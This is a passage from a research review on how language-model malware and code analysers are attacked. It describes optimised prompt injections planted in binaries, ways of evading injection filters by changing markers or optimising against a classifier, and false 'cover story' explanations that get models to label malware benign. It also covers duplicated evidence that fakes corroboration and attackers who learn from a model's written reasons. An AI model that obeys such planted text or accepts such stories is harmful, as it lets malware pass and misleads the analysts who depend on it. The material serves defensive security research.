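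Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the false answer, and C is everything the model has received, including the planted string. The search keeps the best pairs, recombines them, replaces some words with synonyms and rescores the results. It stops when the model's answer mentions the false behaviour and leaves out the real one.

This requires access to the model's probabilities, which an attacker has for an open model but usually not for a commercial scanner. The attacker could instead run the search on an open model and try the result on the scanner. Crawford and colleagues tried the two single-function programs on GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, without repeating the search, and both misled it. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (Crawford and McClure, 2026), a follow-up with 20 programs, reports success rates of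 100% on Qwen3-8B and 65% on GPT-OSS-120B. The programs were short exercises, not malware. A large malicious program would give the agent many more functions to examine, and some of them might contradict the false account.

### Filtering out the planted text

Crawford and McClure then tried to remove the planted text before it reached the model, using a simple rule that searched for the angle-bracket markers in the fake working record. Replacing the angle brackets with square ones defeated the rule in all 20 programs. The change also weakened the attack, which still misled Qwen3-8B in eight cases and GPT-OSS-120B in ten.

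Their second filter was a classifier trained on embeddings from a smaller Qwen model. It could check either the list of strings in a program or the decompiled code of each function. Four of the 20 programs had planted text in two functions, which makes 24 such functions in total.

| Attack | Text that the filter checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | String listings | Filter caught 20 of 20 |
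| Original | Decompiled functions | Filter caught 15 of 24 |
| With square brackets | String listings | Filter caught 20 of 20 |
| With square brackets | Decompiled functions | Filter caught 17 of 24 |
| Adapted to the filter | String listings | Attack passed the filter and misled the model in 20 of 20 |
| Adapted to the filter | Decompiled functions | Attack passed the filter and misled the model in 13 of 20 |

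For the adapted attacks, the search used a combined score:

log(1 − P(malicious)) + λ × log P(false answer)

The first term rises as the filter becomes less likely to raise a flag, the second rises as the model becomes more likely to give the false answer, and λ sets the balance between them. The search could also vary the markers. In a separate test, Crawford and McClure kept the planted text out of the string listing but left it in the decompiled code, and the attack worked for 18 of the 20 programs.

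These attackers could see both the filter's score and the model's probabilities, so their result of 13 out of 20 is closer to a worst case than to what an outsider would achieve. The filter was also trained on only 40 attacked programs, and more data might improve it. But its perfect result on the original attacks overstated how much protection it gave.

### Planted actions in RARE-Bench

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Binaries Talk Back*, tested larger models on RARE-Bench, a benchmark of harmless C programs such as configuration parsers and serial-number checks. Each program has a clean version, an adversarial version with planted content and a control version with extra harmless content. All three pass the same behaviour checks, so a consistent difference in the model's responses should come from what the analysis tools extracted, not from what the program does.

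RARE-Bench's scoring separates reading planted text from acting on it. Suppose a string describes the program as a harmless configuration parser and recommends skipping the network checks. A model can safely quote the string if it still runs the checks, but it fails if it skips them because of the string. The benchmark also tests whether models count several views of the same planted string as independent evidence, which is more a problem of false evidence than of hidden instructions.

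In the main experiment on planted instructions, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each analysed 20 programs and proposed what to do next. When the prompt mixed the program's text with everything else, the models proposed the planted unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases. They never proposed it for the clean versions. When the prompt labelled the program's text as data and kept it separate from the analyst's instructions, they still proposed the action in 15 of 40 cases. Because labelling did not eliminate the unsafe proposals, Santos-Grueiro adds a check outside the model before any action can run.

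Two other experiments found much less influence. In an exploratory study that also included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the models accepted the planted conclusion or action in 38 of 480 cases (7.9%) without special protection. Those cases included false evidence and misleading notes as well as orders. Among directly comparable pairs of clean and adversarial programs, the rate was 3.9 percentage points higher with the planted content (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 9.6), so the true effect could be zero.

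The third experiment used 16 new programs and output from three real analysis tools, Ghidra, r2pipe and angr. The planted string reached the model in all 32 sessions, and neither model proposed the unsafe action in any of them.

Both results, 35 of 40 and 0 of 32, came from GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so a difference between models cannot explain the gap. The later test used different programs, presented the tools' output as structured records and let the models request actions only from a fixed catalogue. Any of these changes could have mattered, and the experiments don't separate their effects. Santos-Grueiro also cites work by Chang and colleagues in which the setup had a large effect in the opposite direction. Planted instructions led GPT-4o to run code in 2–4% of cases as a single agent and in 72–80% as part of a multi-agent system.

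### Whether planted orders backfire

Defenders can reply that current models mostly ignore crude planted instructions and may treat them as evidence that a file is malicious. Developers of legitimate programs have little reason to include messages for malware analysts, and Cohen recommends treating an attempted injection as a warning sign whatever the model's verdict. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen reported the planted text in the Shai-Hulud sample, and Sublime's analyser reported the fake browser record. EMBER's trees would not have this clue. Adding a crude instruction could therefore make malware easier for a good language model to detect.

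This works less well for text that does not look like an order. Crawford and colleagues' string resembled output from a tool the agent had just used, and Gaslight's messages resembled routine errors. Treating suspicious text as proof of malice can also cause false alarms. When Microsoft first searched for tag characters, it found legitimate emails with the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which are built from the same characters. After it excluded those, most of the remaining matches before the phishing campaign were also harmless, and some came from researchers forwarding or testing samples. Security software that tests for prompt injection would also contain examples of it.

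A model's safeguards can also help the attacker. The weapons text in the Shai-Hulud sample stopped Claude's analysis by triggering its safeguards, and stricter safeguards might make this attack more reliable. An operator can limit the damage by never treating a refused file as clean, but then has to pay for a second analysis of every refused file, which an attacker could exploit by sending many of them.

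Skynet's failure is weak evidence that a careful attacker would fail. Check Point's researchers thought its instruction was probably far from working, and Lowd and Meek's spam experiments showed how much preparation can matter. The RARE-Bench results are more worrying because they involve a recent model, an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5, although later models may respond differently.

Prompted analysers clearly have a weakness here that feature-based detectors lack, but none of these experiments measured how often a planted instruction changes a correct "malicious" verdict to "benign" across a collection of real malware. Crawford and colleagues misled an agent about harmless programs, Santos-Grueiro counted proposed actions, and Cohen tested one malicious file.

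## False explanations that models accept as evidence

Few of the functions that malware uses are harmful in themselves. A program that captures the screen, records keystrokes and restarts after every reboot could be spyware, or it could be part of a company's security software, watching for intruders. Like a human analyst, a language-model analyser has to work out what these functions are for, or it will flag a lot of legitimate software.

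In a cover-story attack, the attacker adds a false but plausible explanation for the suspicious evidence, without giving the model any instructions. The model still finds the suspicious functions but concludes that they are innocent. A filter that looks for planted instructions will not detect the attack, and a model that reliably ignores such instructions may still accept the explanation. The case for language models rests on their ability to judge what a program is for, and a cover story influences that judgement.

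### The ALIBI experiment

Choi and colleagues tested false explanations on compiled malware. Their attack, ALIBI, adds a small block of text that the computer never runs. The text presents the program as a commercial security product running a self-test and gives routine reasons for behaviour that would otherwise look suspicious. The attack also changes a few descriptive details of the file to match. It leaves the code and the list of imported functions unchanged, so the analyser still receives the original evidence. The researchers infer from this that the malware would still work, but did not run the altered files to check.

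The attacker submits each file once and does not know the analyser's prompt. The evidence bundle contains headers, section details, imports and printable strings, but no decompiled code. The Windows results below are for the 35 files that Gemini 2.5 Pro had labelled malicious before the attack.

| Files | Model | Labelled benign after the attack | Given any label below malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
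| 35 Windows | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 (85.7%) | 31 (88.6%) |
| 35 Windows | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 (71.4%) |
| 35 Windows | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 (42.9%) |
| 40 Linux | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 (40.0%) | 18 (45.0%) |
| 40 Linux | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 1 (2.5%) |
| 40 Linux | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 3 (7.5%) |

When Choi and colleagues planted direct orders in the same 35 Windows files instead, Gemini labelled none of them benign. How well a model resists orders is therefore not a reliable sign of how well it resists explanations.

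GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never called an attacked file benign. The average size of their downgrades implies that all 15 of Claude's were to "suspicious", and that 22 of GPT's 25 were to "suspicious" and the other three to "unknown". A downgrade can still help the attacker, because analysts usually deal with files labelled malicious first.

GPT may have rated some of these files only suspicious before the attack. It labelled nine files suspicious both before and after it. If all nine are among the 35, the attack caused at most 16 of the 25 downgrades. Claude had only one such file, so its figure is probably more accurate.

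The sample is also only 35 files, so Gemini's 85.7% is compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 94%, and a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and the large difference between the three tested models suggests that the results may not apply to them.

### Why the story has to fit

Choi and colleagues also compared three stories on Gemini, using the same 35 Windows files but leaving out the matching file details. Gemini labelled 14 files benign when the text described the program as a harmless academic sample, 18 when it described authorised security testing, and 29 when it described the security product's self-test. The self-test story includes a reason for each suspicious behaviour, while the academic story asserts good intentions without explaining why the program needs to capture the screen.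 Adding the matching file details to the self-test story raised the total only from 29 to 30, which could easily be noise.

The false explanation was less plausible for the Linux malware. Much of it resembled botnet software, which takes over internet-connected devices such as routers and cameras. A security product has an obvious reason to monitor a Windows computer, but not to behave like a program that spreads across these devices. Choi and colleagues think this is why Gemini labelled only 40% of the Linux files benign.

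The comparison of the three stories makes that explanation plausible, but the Linux malware may also have been easier to recognise. GPT still labelled 39 of the 40 Linux files malicious after the attack, compared with 10 of the 35 Windows files. The two Gemini rates also have different denominators. The Linux rate is a share of all 40 files, and Choi and colleagues do not report how many of those Gemini had labelled malicious before the attack.

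In small pilot tests, when the story contradicted the rest of the file, models treated the contradictions as a sign that the program was masquerading as something else. When Claude kept its malicious verdict, it wrote that real products rarely contain text justifying themselves to reverse engineers, and it compared the file's imports with those expected of the claimed product. This gives some support to the view that understanding makes a detector more robust, since EMBER's trees could not use either kind of reasoning. But the same general ability also led Gemini to accept the story.

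### Telling the model to be sceptical

The simplest defence is to warn the model. Without mentioning cover stories, Choi and colleagues told Gemini that the attacker controls a file's strings and metadata, and that it should verify any claims the file contains about itself. In a new run on the 35 Windows files, Gemini labelled 29 benign without the warning and 15 with it. The number given any label below malicious fell from 31 to 22. No file received a more benign label with the warning than without it.

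The warning halved the attack's success rate, but Gemini still labelled 43% of the malware benign. The true benefit could be smaller, because an attacker who expected the warning could revise the false explanation. The warning may also cause false alarms. The experiment included no legitimate software, so it did not test whether the warning would make Gemini flag real security products, which describe themselves the same way the malware did.

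*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), a study of code auditing, suggests why warnings may be unreliable. Liu and Gao asked models to look for vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions and gave them notes from a static-analysis tool, some of which they had falsified. A false assurance stated that a missing safety check was present, while a false alarm stated that an existing check was missing. Replacing true notes with false assurances about the same code made most models miss more vulnerabilities and cut detection by 19 percentage points for the two worst affected. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations.

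The models seem to have checked false alarms more often than false assurances. During the audit, deepseek-chat disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only about 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request to check each statement against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually tell that an assurance was false, but often did not check during the audit. Liu and Gao suggest that a note reporting a missing check makes the model look for one, whereas a note saying the check exists gives it a reason not to look. Most of the other models showed the same asymmetry, though one that flagged nearly everything did not.

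They then tried to make the models check assurances too. The best change to the prompt presented each assurance as a claim to verify, and raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on functions with false assurances from 64% to 82%. On new functions, the same change raised accuracy only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. Moving the check into a separate request worked better. The model first compared every note with the code, then the auditor received a list of the notes that the code contradicted. In a test planned in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66%. For a second model, qwen-plus, the increase from 78% to 84% was not statistically significant.

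Choi and colleagues' warning had a larger effect than this and may hold up better, but they tested it on one model and one set of 35 files. ALIBI's text should also be easier for a model to resist than Liu and Gao's false notes, because it came from the suspect file. The notes appeared to come from the operator's own tool, which a model has some reason to trust.

### Claims that the model can check

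False reassurance does not always work. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs, each with one known vulnerability, and added comments stating, for example, that a security team had already approved the code. Across eight models, the comments changed detection rates by at most about five percentage points in either direction, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that ALIBI misled most, detected 91.9% of the vulnerabilities with or without the comments.

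The most likely reason is that the models could compare the comments with the code. If a comment states that a database query is safe but the next line builds the query from unchecked input, the comment is false. Gemini could not make this comparison in the ALIBI experiment because the evidence bundle contained no code. A list of imports can show that a program can capture the screen, but not where the images go. Purpose also matters more for malware than for vulnerabilities. A flaw is a vulnerability whatever the programmer intended, but the same screen-capture code can be legitimate in one program and malicious in another.

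Thornton's test may miss some successful deceptions. It counted any answer containing a keyword for the vulnerability as a detection, even if the answer mentioned SQL injection only to dismiss it. Thornton also used a fixed set of comments and did not let an attacker refine them against a particular model.

Results from code review fit the same explanation. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) paired each of 150 code changes that reintroduced known vulnerabilities with 15 misleading descriptions. At least one of two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, approved 1,062 of the 2,250 combinations. The models most often approved changes whose descriptions claimed prior approval, a favourable expert review or a bug fix. They caught most changes described as routine tidying, a claim they could check by reading the code. The prompt did not mention security, so a dedicated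 security reviewer might have approved fewer changes.

Merely telling a model that code is legitimate has mixed effects on detection. In March 2026, Cloudflare found scripts on Workers, its service for running customers' code, that contained thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI reviewers. The notices stated in several languages that the code was legitimate, but did not explain anything suspicious in it. For Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), researchers scattered similar notices through 100 malicious or abusive scripts and tested seven unnamed models. Twenty notices cut one model's detection rate from 90% to 67% and another's from 72% to 67%. The other five models detected at least as many scripts as they had without notices. With 1,000 notices, all five detected more than they had without any.

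According to Cloudflare, the notices worked best when they made up less than 1% of a script, with average detection at 53.3%, compared with 67.3% for unaltered scripts. File size probably explains much of this difference, because notices make up such a small share only in large files. Without notices, the models detected only 17.6% of scripts over 3 MB. Adding 20 notices lowered this to 12.3%, but raised detection from 94.1% to 99.0% in scripts under 100 KB. Hiding malicious code in a large harmless library reduced detection far more than adding notices that called the code harmless, partly because some scripts were too long for the models to read in full.

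### One string reported by three tools

An attacker can also make one false statement look like several independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a program contains the text "credential_dump_enabled", which suggests that it steals passwords, but has no code that does so. One tool lists the text among the program's strings, a second shows it in decompiled code, and a third includes it in a summary of possible capabilities. The three reports seem to confirm one another, but they all repeat a single string that the program's author wrote.

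Santos-Grueiro tested this false corroboration in RARE-Bench, the previous section's set of harmless programs with planted content. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote a draft report on 16 programs, citing records from Ghidra, r2pipe and angr to support each claim. A fixed rule outside the model then accepted a claim if enough suitable records supported it.

| Evidence in the draft | How the rule counted records | False claims accepted |
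|---|---|---|
| One tool at a time | Separately | 0 of 16 for each tool |
| All three tools | Separately | 32 of 32 |
| All three tools | Grouped by common origin | 0 of 32 |

The rule accepted all 32 true claims in a comparison set, whether it counted records separately or in groups.

Santos-Grueiro designed the programs to produce repeated evidence, and the result depends on a rule that counts records, so the 32 of 32 does not estimate how often this happens in practice. The models also contributed to the failure. In 47 of the 48 single-tool drafts, they cited no suitable record for the false claim, but they cited enough suitable records when they had all three tools' output. The experiment does not show why, because combining the tools changed both how much the evidence was repeated and how it appeared in the prompt.

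Records that share a source can be difficult to identify. In half of the programs, the three records pointed to the same place in the file, and a rule that grouped records by location rejected the false claim. In the other half, they pointed to different places even though they still came from one source. The location rule accepted all 16 false claims in these programs, and only a rule that traced how each record was produced rejected them. Grouping also did not help with ordinary mistakes. In the clean versions of the programs, which had no planted content, both rules accepted the false claim in 6 of 32 cases.

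These false claims made harmless programs look dangerous, the reverse of what ALIBI does. An attacker could use them to waste analysts' time, but to hide malware, the attacker would have to repeat evidence that it is harmless, which Santos-Grueiro did not test. A counting rule would presumably be just as easy to mislead in that direction, but the models might be easier to mislead if they accept reassuring claims as readily as they did in Liu and Gao's experiments.

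### Comparison with the good-word attack

Choi and colleagues' edits also affected Windows Defender, a conventional product. It had detected 39 of the 50 original Windows files, but missed 10 of those 39 after the attack. Defender does not interpret the story, so the researchers attribute the misses to the new text and altered details disrupting the patterns it matches. They did not test this explanation by trying meaningless text of the same length. By the strict measure, the edits defeated Gemini for 86% of files, Defender for 26%, and GPT and Claude for none. The 40 Linux files add nothing to the comparison because Defender had detected none of them before the attack.

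Like the good words that spammers add to their messages, a cover story leaves the incriminating evidence in place and adds harmless-looking material to offset it. Both tactics work because the detector counts material supplied by the attacker as evidence of innocence, a weakness that is at least twenty years old.

The effect of a cover story on a language model depends on how well it explains the other evidence, which is why the self-test story worked on twice as many files as the academic one. In the small spam filter described earlier, by contrast, "meeting" lowers the score by 0.7 whatever else the message contains, and every further good word lowers it again. Adding more text does not necessarily help against a language model. In Choi and colleagues' pilot tests, a model recognised repeated passages of harmless legal text as padding. The attacker needs a story that suits the type of malware,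 but one may be enough, since the same text was used for all 35 Windows files.

False corroboration is even closer to an old problem with naive Bayes filters, which add up the weights of words as if each were independent evidence. If two words nearly always occur together, the filter counts one clue twice, as Santos-Grueiro's first rule counted one string three times.

The old defence is harder to transfer to language models. A monotone detector resists good words because nothing an attacker adds can lower its score. An operator could try something similar with a language model by removing any text in which a program describes itself, but this would have the same drawback as the monotone spam filter, which could not block the prize message and still deliver the office email about a raffle. A genuine security product may import every function that the spyware does, so an analyser that ignores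 all explanations would have to flag both programs or clear both. To tell them apart, it would need evidence that the attacker cannot simply write into the file, such as a valid digital signature from the company named in the text.

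## What detailed written answers give to attackers and analysts

The written justification that a language-model analyser gives for its verdict may be a weakness. An attacker can learn from the reasons, a false reason can mislead an analyst, and other software may fail to parse the answer. But an analyst can check a stated reason against the file, which is impossible with a bare score.

### Reasons as feedback to the attacker

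What an attacker learns from a detector depends partly on the form of its answer. The small spam filter described earlier scores the prize message 4.0 and blocks any message that scores above 2.5. Suppose the spammer doesn't know the filter's weights.

| Filter's answer | What the spammer can learn |
|---|---|
| "Blocked" | Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 3.3, but the answer is still "blocked", so the test looks like a failure. |
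| A score | The same test shows that "meeting" is worth −0.7. One test per word would reveal every weight. |
| "Blocked because it offers a prize" | Without any tests, the spammer knows which word to disguise. Writing "pr1ze" lowers the score to 2.0, and the message gets through. |

A written reason is less exact than a score, but it can spare an attacker from searching for what influenced the verdict. Drebin, a feature-based detector, uses a linear classifier that can list the exact contribution of every feature in an app, including each permission it requests. Publishing that list would help an attacker more than a paragraph of prose would. Disclosing reasons therefore creates a risk with either kind of detector.

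LAMLAD, Lan and Nait-Abdesselam's attack on Android detectors, relies on an analyser model's written explanations. Each time the analyser returns the verdict "malicious", LAMLAD adds its explanation to the manipulator model's next prompt and uses it to search for relevant passages of Android documentation. The verdict most often changed on the second attempt, the first to use an explanation, when Gemini was the manipulator, and on the third when GPT-4o was. The resulting feature lists evaded three separate feature-based classifiers for up to 97% of apps.

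It is unclear how much the explanations contributed, because Lan and Nait-Abdesselam did not run a version in which the manipulator received only the label. Each extra round also gave the manipulator another chance to pick an effective feature, and older attacks had succeeded for most apps without written explanations.

The development of ALIBI, the cover-story attack, gives a clearer example of useful feedback. An early version of the story named particular functions in the program, and some models described this text as an attempt to excuse the file to reverse engineers. Choi and colleagues learned from this description why the story had failed, which they could not have learned from a verdict of "malicious" alone, and they rewrote the story in a different style.

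### Lower confidence under the same verdict

An attack can lower a model's stated confidence without changing its label. GPT-5.5 Pro labelled ten of ALIBI's Windows files malicious both before and after Choi and colleagues added the cover story, but its stated confidence fell by an average of 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. On nine files that it labelled suspicious both times, the average fall was 0.068. The other models' confidence changed less on files that they labelled malicious both times. Claude Opus 4.7's fell by only 0.019 on 20 files, and Gemini's did not change on four.

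These groups are small and exclude the files that the attack downgraded, where the story presumably had more influence. The effect of such a fall depends on how the operator uses the confidence score. If a company automatically isolates any file that the model labels malicious with a confidence of at least 0.90, a fall of 0.074 from 0.95 would put the file below that threshold and leave it for a person to review. A log that recorded only labels would show no change. Choi and colleagues suggest that lower confidence or weaker reasoning could also sway a human analyst, but they did not test this with people.

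A feature-based detector's confidence score can fall in the same way. For example, the word "meeting" lowers the spam filter's score for a message that it still blocks. A language model has the further problem that its written text can contradict the rest of its answer.

In all 32 RARE-Bench cases where three tools repeated evidence from one source, Santos-Grueiro found that a fixed rule correctly rejected a false claim, but the models repeated it in a free-text field that the rule did not check. An analyst who read that field would have seen the rejected claim. Santos-Grueiro solved this by having ordinary software write the final report from the checked claims alone. All 864 reports produced this way matched the rule's decisions, but this method also removes any useful observation outside the permitted claims.

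### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Suppose a model flags a file because it shows signs of packing, but writes that the file steals passwords. If the file does steal passwords, the explanation is correct and may help an analyst, but it is unfaithful because it does not give the reason for the verdict. An engineer who took it as the reason might wrongly expect the model to catch similar password stealers that are not packed.

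Some systems produce explanations that cannot fully describe the decision. AsmRAG, the function-matching system, calculates its verdict arithmetically, and a second language model then writes about one of the flagged functions. Explanations requested after a verdict have a similar problem. For one analysis of justifications, Choi had to query the models again, and describes the new texts as separate responses rather than the justifications behind the recorded verdicts.

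Even reasoning that a model writes before its verdict may not reflect how it reached that verdict. Choi cites earlier experiments by Turpin and colleagues, who found that explanations can omit factors that influenced the answer. Lanham and colleagues altered models' reasoning text and found that how much the models relied on it varied with the task and the model.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) tested this on phishing with fine-tuned open models. Its measure, CC-SHAP, compares estimates of how much each word of the email contributed to the prediction and to the explanation. The Llama models' explanations matched their predictions more closely than the Wizard model's did, but the Wizard model was more accurate. These models are older than the leading commercial ones, which may behave differently.

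Other studies test whether explanations are correct, which is easier. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) used a language model to score explanations against descriptions of the real attacks. Average scores on the four tasks ranged from 3.79 to 4.64 out of 5, and two researchers who rated 30 of the explanations by hand gave slightly higher marks. But the test covered only activity that the models had correctly flagged, so it left out explanations of wrong verdicts, which are the most likely to mislead.

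*Detection and Explanation of PowerShell Malware with LLMs* (2026) removed the code that a model had identified as malicious from each malicious script, then scanned the script again on VirusTotal. A large fall in the detection score suggests that the removed code was harmful, but it doesn't show that the model's own verdict depended on that code. Testing that would require giving the shortened script back to the same model.

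Giving a model more background does not always improve its explanations. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Explainable Malware Analysis*, Ng (2026) asked several models to explain VirusTotal reports with and without passages retrieved from a library of security knowledge. The passages often made the explanations worse by adding loosely related or generic material. In the LAMLAD study, by contrast, retrieved documentation raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 80% to 97% and cut its false-positive rate from 17% to 2%. One likely reason is that a bare list of Android features needs interpreting, whereas a VirusTotal report already describes what the scanners found.

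People also have trouble explaining correct decisions. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, 2026) studied 12 staff of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation for attacks. They made the right decision in 83% of cases, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause of the alarm. A model's poor explanations are therefore a weak reason to prefer a human analyst.

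### Answers that other software cannot use

A detector's answer often goes to another program, which may quarantine the file or open a case, so the verdict must be in a known place and form. Santos-Grueiro asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. In the two main set-ups, software could recover valid JSON from at least 98% of the answers, but only 82% to 83% met the basic specification for the contents without software filling in missing values.

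When Santos-Grueiro applied a rule of rejecting every faulty answer to 2,875 stored answers, the number of successfully completed tasks fell from 2,475 to 2,073. The rule also did little for security, since it stopped only two of the 38 answers in which a model had accepted a planted conclusion or action. Repairing faulty answers is dangerous too, because if the software fills in a missing verdict with "benign", an attacker only has to make the model leave the verdict out.

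This problem seems fixable. In Santos-Grueiro's two later experiments, with new prompts and only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all 1,216 answers met their specifications.

Long answers also cost more, because providers usually charge for each token generated. An attacker can try to raise the bill with text that prompts the model to reason at length, as the fake Gmail notice apparently did. A limit on output length caps the cost, but it can cut off the verdict if the model writes its reasons first. The prompt in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* puts a "deliberation" field before the verdict. An answer cut off before the verdict needs the same handling as a refusal.

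### How explanations affect people's decisions

The main argument for written reasons is that people can use them to catch mistakes. If the reason given for flagging a text message is that its link leads to a domain unrelated to the postal service, the recipient can check whether that is true, which they can't do with a score of 0.93.

In *Can You Walk Me Through It?*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this with 175 people, 40% of them aged 65 or over. Participants judged text messages as legitimate or fraudulent, read a report from a language-model system called SmishX, and judged them again. SmishX follows each link, looks up the domain's history, examines a screenshot of the page and searches for the brand, then explains its verdict. Participants' accuracy rose from 71.2% to 92.8%.

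Wang and colleagues showed 50 of the participants a phishing message that SmishX had wrongly called legitimate. About half misjudged it at first, and 44 misjudged it after reading SmishX's report. Participants were generally more sceptical of "legitimate" verdicts, rejecting 11.5% of them compared with 2.9% of "phishing" verdicts, but most still accepted this one. One message is too few to give a reliable error rate, though the report clearly led more participants to the wrong answer.

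In *Explain, Don’t Just Warn!* (2025), people who received specific, generated explanations of phishing websites identified phishing more accurately than those who received generic warnings. *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty* (2025), a survey experiment with 489 people, found that advice about the particular email worked better than generic advice, but that errors in the advice could lower accuracy.

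None of these results separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the verdict. SmishX's users saw both together, and a correct verdict alone might have helped them nearly as much. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions with and without explanations outside security, using census and student data. Adding explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy, but neutral and mildly persuasive ones made people follow the AI more often. The most persuasive explanations had less effect.

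*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern with an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time. Participants followed about 61% of its wrong advice. When the advice was presented in more detail, they agreed with it more often but were no better at telling right advice from wrong. In a fact-checking experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people used 73% of correct predictions and 36% of incorrect ones. They found the underlying evidence useful more often than anything else they were offered, including the explanations. This suggests that a security tool should show the relevant string, link or piece of code next to each reason it gives.

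Professional analysts have more knowledge to check an explanation against, but they may also trust a convincing one too much. *Too Much to Trust?* (2025) surveyed 248 security practitioners and interviewed 24. Participants were willing to accept outputs from a less accurate AI system if the explanation seemed relevant and supported by evidence. A model misled by an attacker's cover story could produce that kind of explanation, with quotations from the attacker's text.

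In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) observed 24 novice and 24 expert reverse engineers. Each worked out what two programs did, with a language model's help on one of them. The researchers scored their written accounts and divided the scores by the time taken. With the model, novices understood the programs about twice as fast and reached the experts' level, while the experts did not improve significantly.

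The model also introduced errors. Three participants reported a nonexistent memory flaw that the model had suggested, and each spent more than three times as long as average on the function concerned. Misunderstandings appeared in ten accounts written with the model and ten written without it. Basque and colleagues' results therefore do not show that the model made people wrong more often overall, but nobody had planted misleading text in these programs.

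An explanation can help only if someone reads it. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model reviewed alerts and closed those it judged harmless. False alarms fell from about 33 a day to about three. But the model also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which it had received evidence of an attack, which removed 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the system had detected from the analysts' queue. A clear written reason for closing those alerts would not have helped unless analysts also reviewed closed alerts.

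Reading the reasons also takes time. The University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes interviews with 32 security professionals, whose AI tools reduced the number of alerts but left them with explanations, confidence scores and evidence trails to interpret.

### Fixed formats and private reasons

An operator can keep some of the benefits of written reasons by restricting their form. Choi's MARS system can make a model list separate claims about a file, each with one of 11 categories and a severity from 1 to 5. A fixed formula outside the model then calculates the verdict:

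score = sum over all claims of (category weight × severity multiplier)

Suspicious use of system functions has a weight of 2.2, signs that a program restarts itself after a reboot 2.0, and signs that a file is harmless −1.5. Each weight is multiplied by 1.0 at severity 3 and by 1.25 at severity 4. If the model reports suspicious functions at severity 4 and restarting at severity 3, the score is 2.2 × 1.25 + 2.0 × 1.0 = 4.75. Each model has its own thresholds. If "suspicious" starts at 2 and "malicious" at 4, this file is labelled malicious.

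Here the listed claims determine the verdict, so an analyst can trace the calculation. The operator can change the weights and rescore old files without running the model again. Choi did this for two models that their provider had since withdrawn. But the format doesn't guarantee that the claims are true or show why the model made them.

The claim system also made the verdicts worse. On 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, all six models were more accurate when asked directly for a label, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. In smaller tests, the claim system gave less consistent alerts and lost more detections when Choi hid certain indicators. Some of this loss may come from the weights, which Choi set in advance instead of learning them from data.

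The negative weight makes the good-word attack possible again. If planted text led the model to record two signs of harmlessness at severity 3, the example's score would fall from 4.75 to 1.75 and the verdict would become "benign". Removing the negative weight would prevent this, although the planted text might still lead the model to omit a suspicious claim or give it a lower severity.

Decision models write no explanation, so there is none to contradict the verdict. But the analyst also has no reasoning to check, and an attacker who can query the model gets an exact score.

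An operator can instead show full reasons to its own analysts and only a label to outside users. This removes attackers' easiest source of feedback, but a developer whose program was wrongly flagged would not learn what to fix, and outside researchers would find the detector's errors harder to diagnose. Withholding the reasons would also not have stopped the attackers in the earlier experiments. Lowd and Meek found good words using only the filter's decision to block or deliver, and LAMLAD got all its explanations from a model that the attacker ran.

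## Rules and language models tested on the same evidence

Most of the attacks described so far targeted only one kind of detector. Lan and Nait-Abdesselam attacked only feature-based classifiers, while Santos-Grueiro tested only language models. Their results cannot show which kind is more brittle, because the samples, permitted edits and number of attempts differed. Choi and colleagues scanned their altered files with Windows Defender, but they had written the cover story to mislead language models. Choi made a better comparison with MARS in October 2026, giving every detector the same evidence and then making the same changes to it.

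### Three ways to reach a verdict

Choi collected 1,195 programs, half for Windows and half for Linux, with about equal numbers of malicious and harmless ones. The malware came from MalwareBazaar, a public archive, and covered 28 families. The harmless programs included signed commercial software, installers, packed applications and Linux packages. For each program, three methods used the same stored evidence bundle, which contained no decompiled code:

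- Fixed rules assigned a label from suspicious items, such as YARA matches.
- In the direct method, a language model chose one of the four labels itself.
- In the claim method, the model listed claims about the program, and the scoring formula from the previous section turned them into a label.

Six models used both the direct and the claim method. Choi counted a program as flagged if its label was "suspicious" or "malicious", and as cleared if its label was "benign".

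| Method | Windows malware flagged | Harmless Windows programs cleared | Linux malware flagged | Harmless Linux programs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 50.7% | 32.7% | 0% | 16.3% |
| Direct verdicts, average of six models | 90.8% | 93.9% | 82.6% | 99.3% |
| Scored claims, average of six models | 80.2% | 77.7% | 67.7% | 97.3% |

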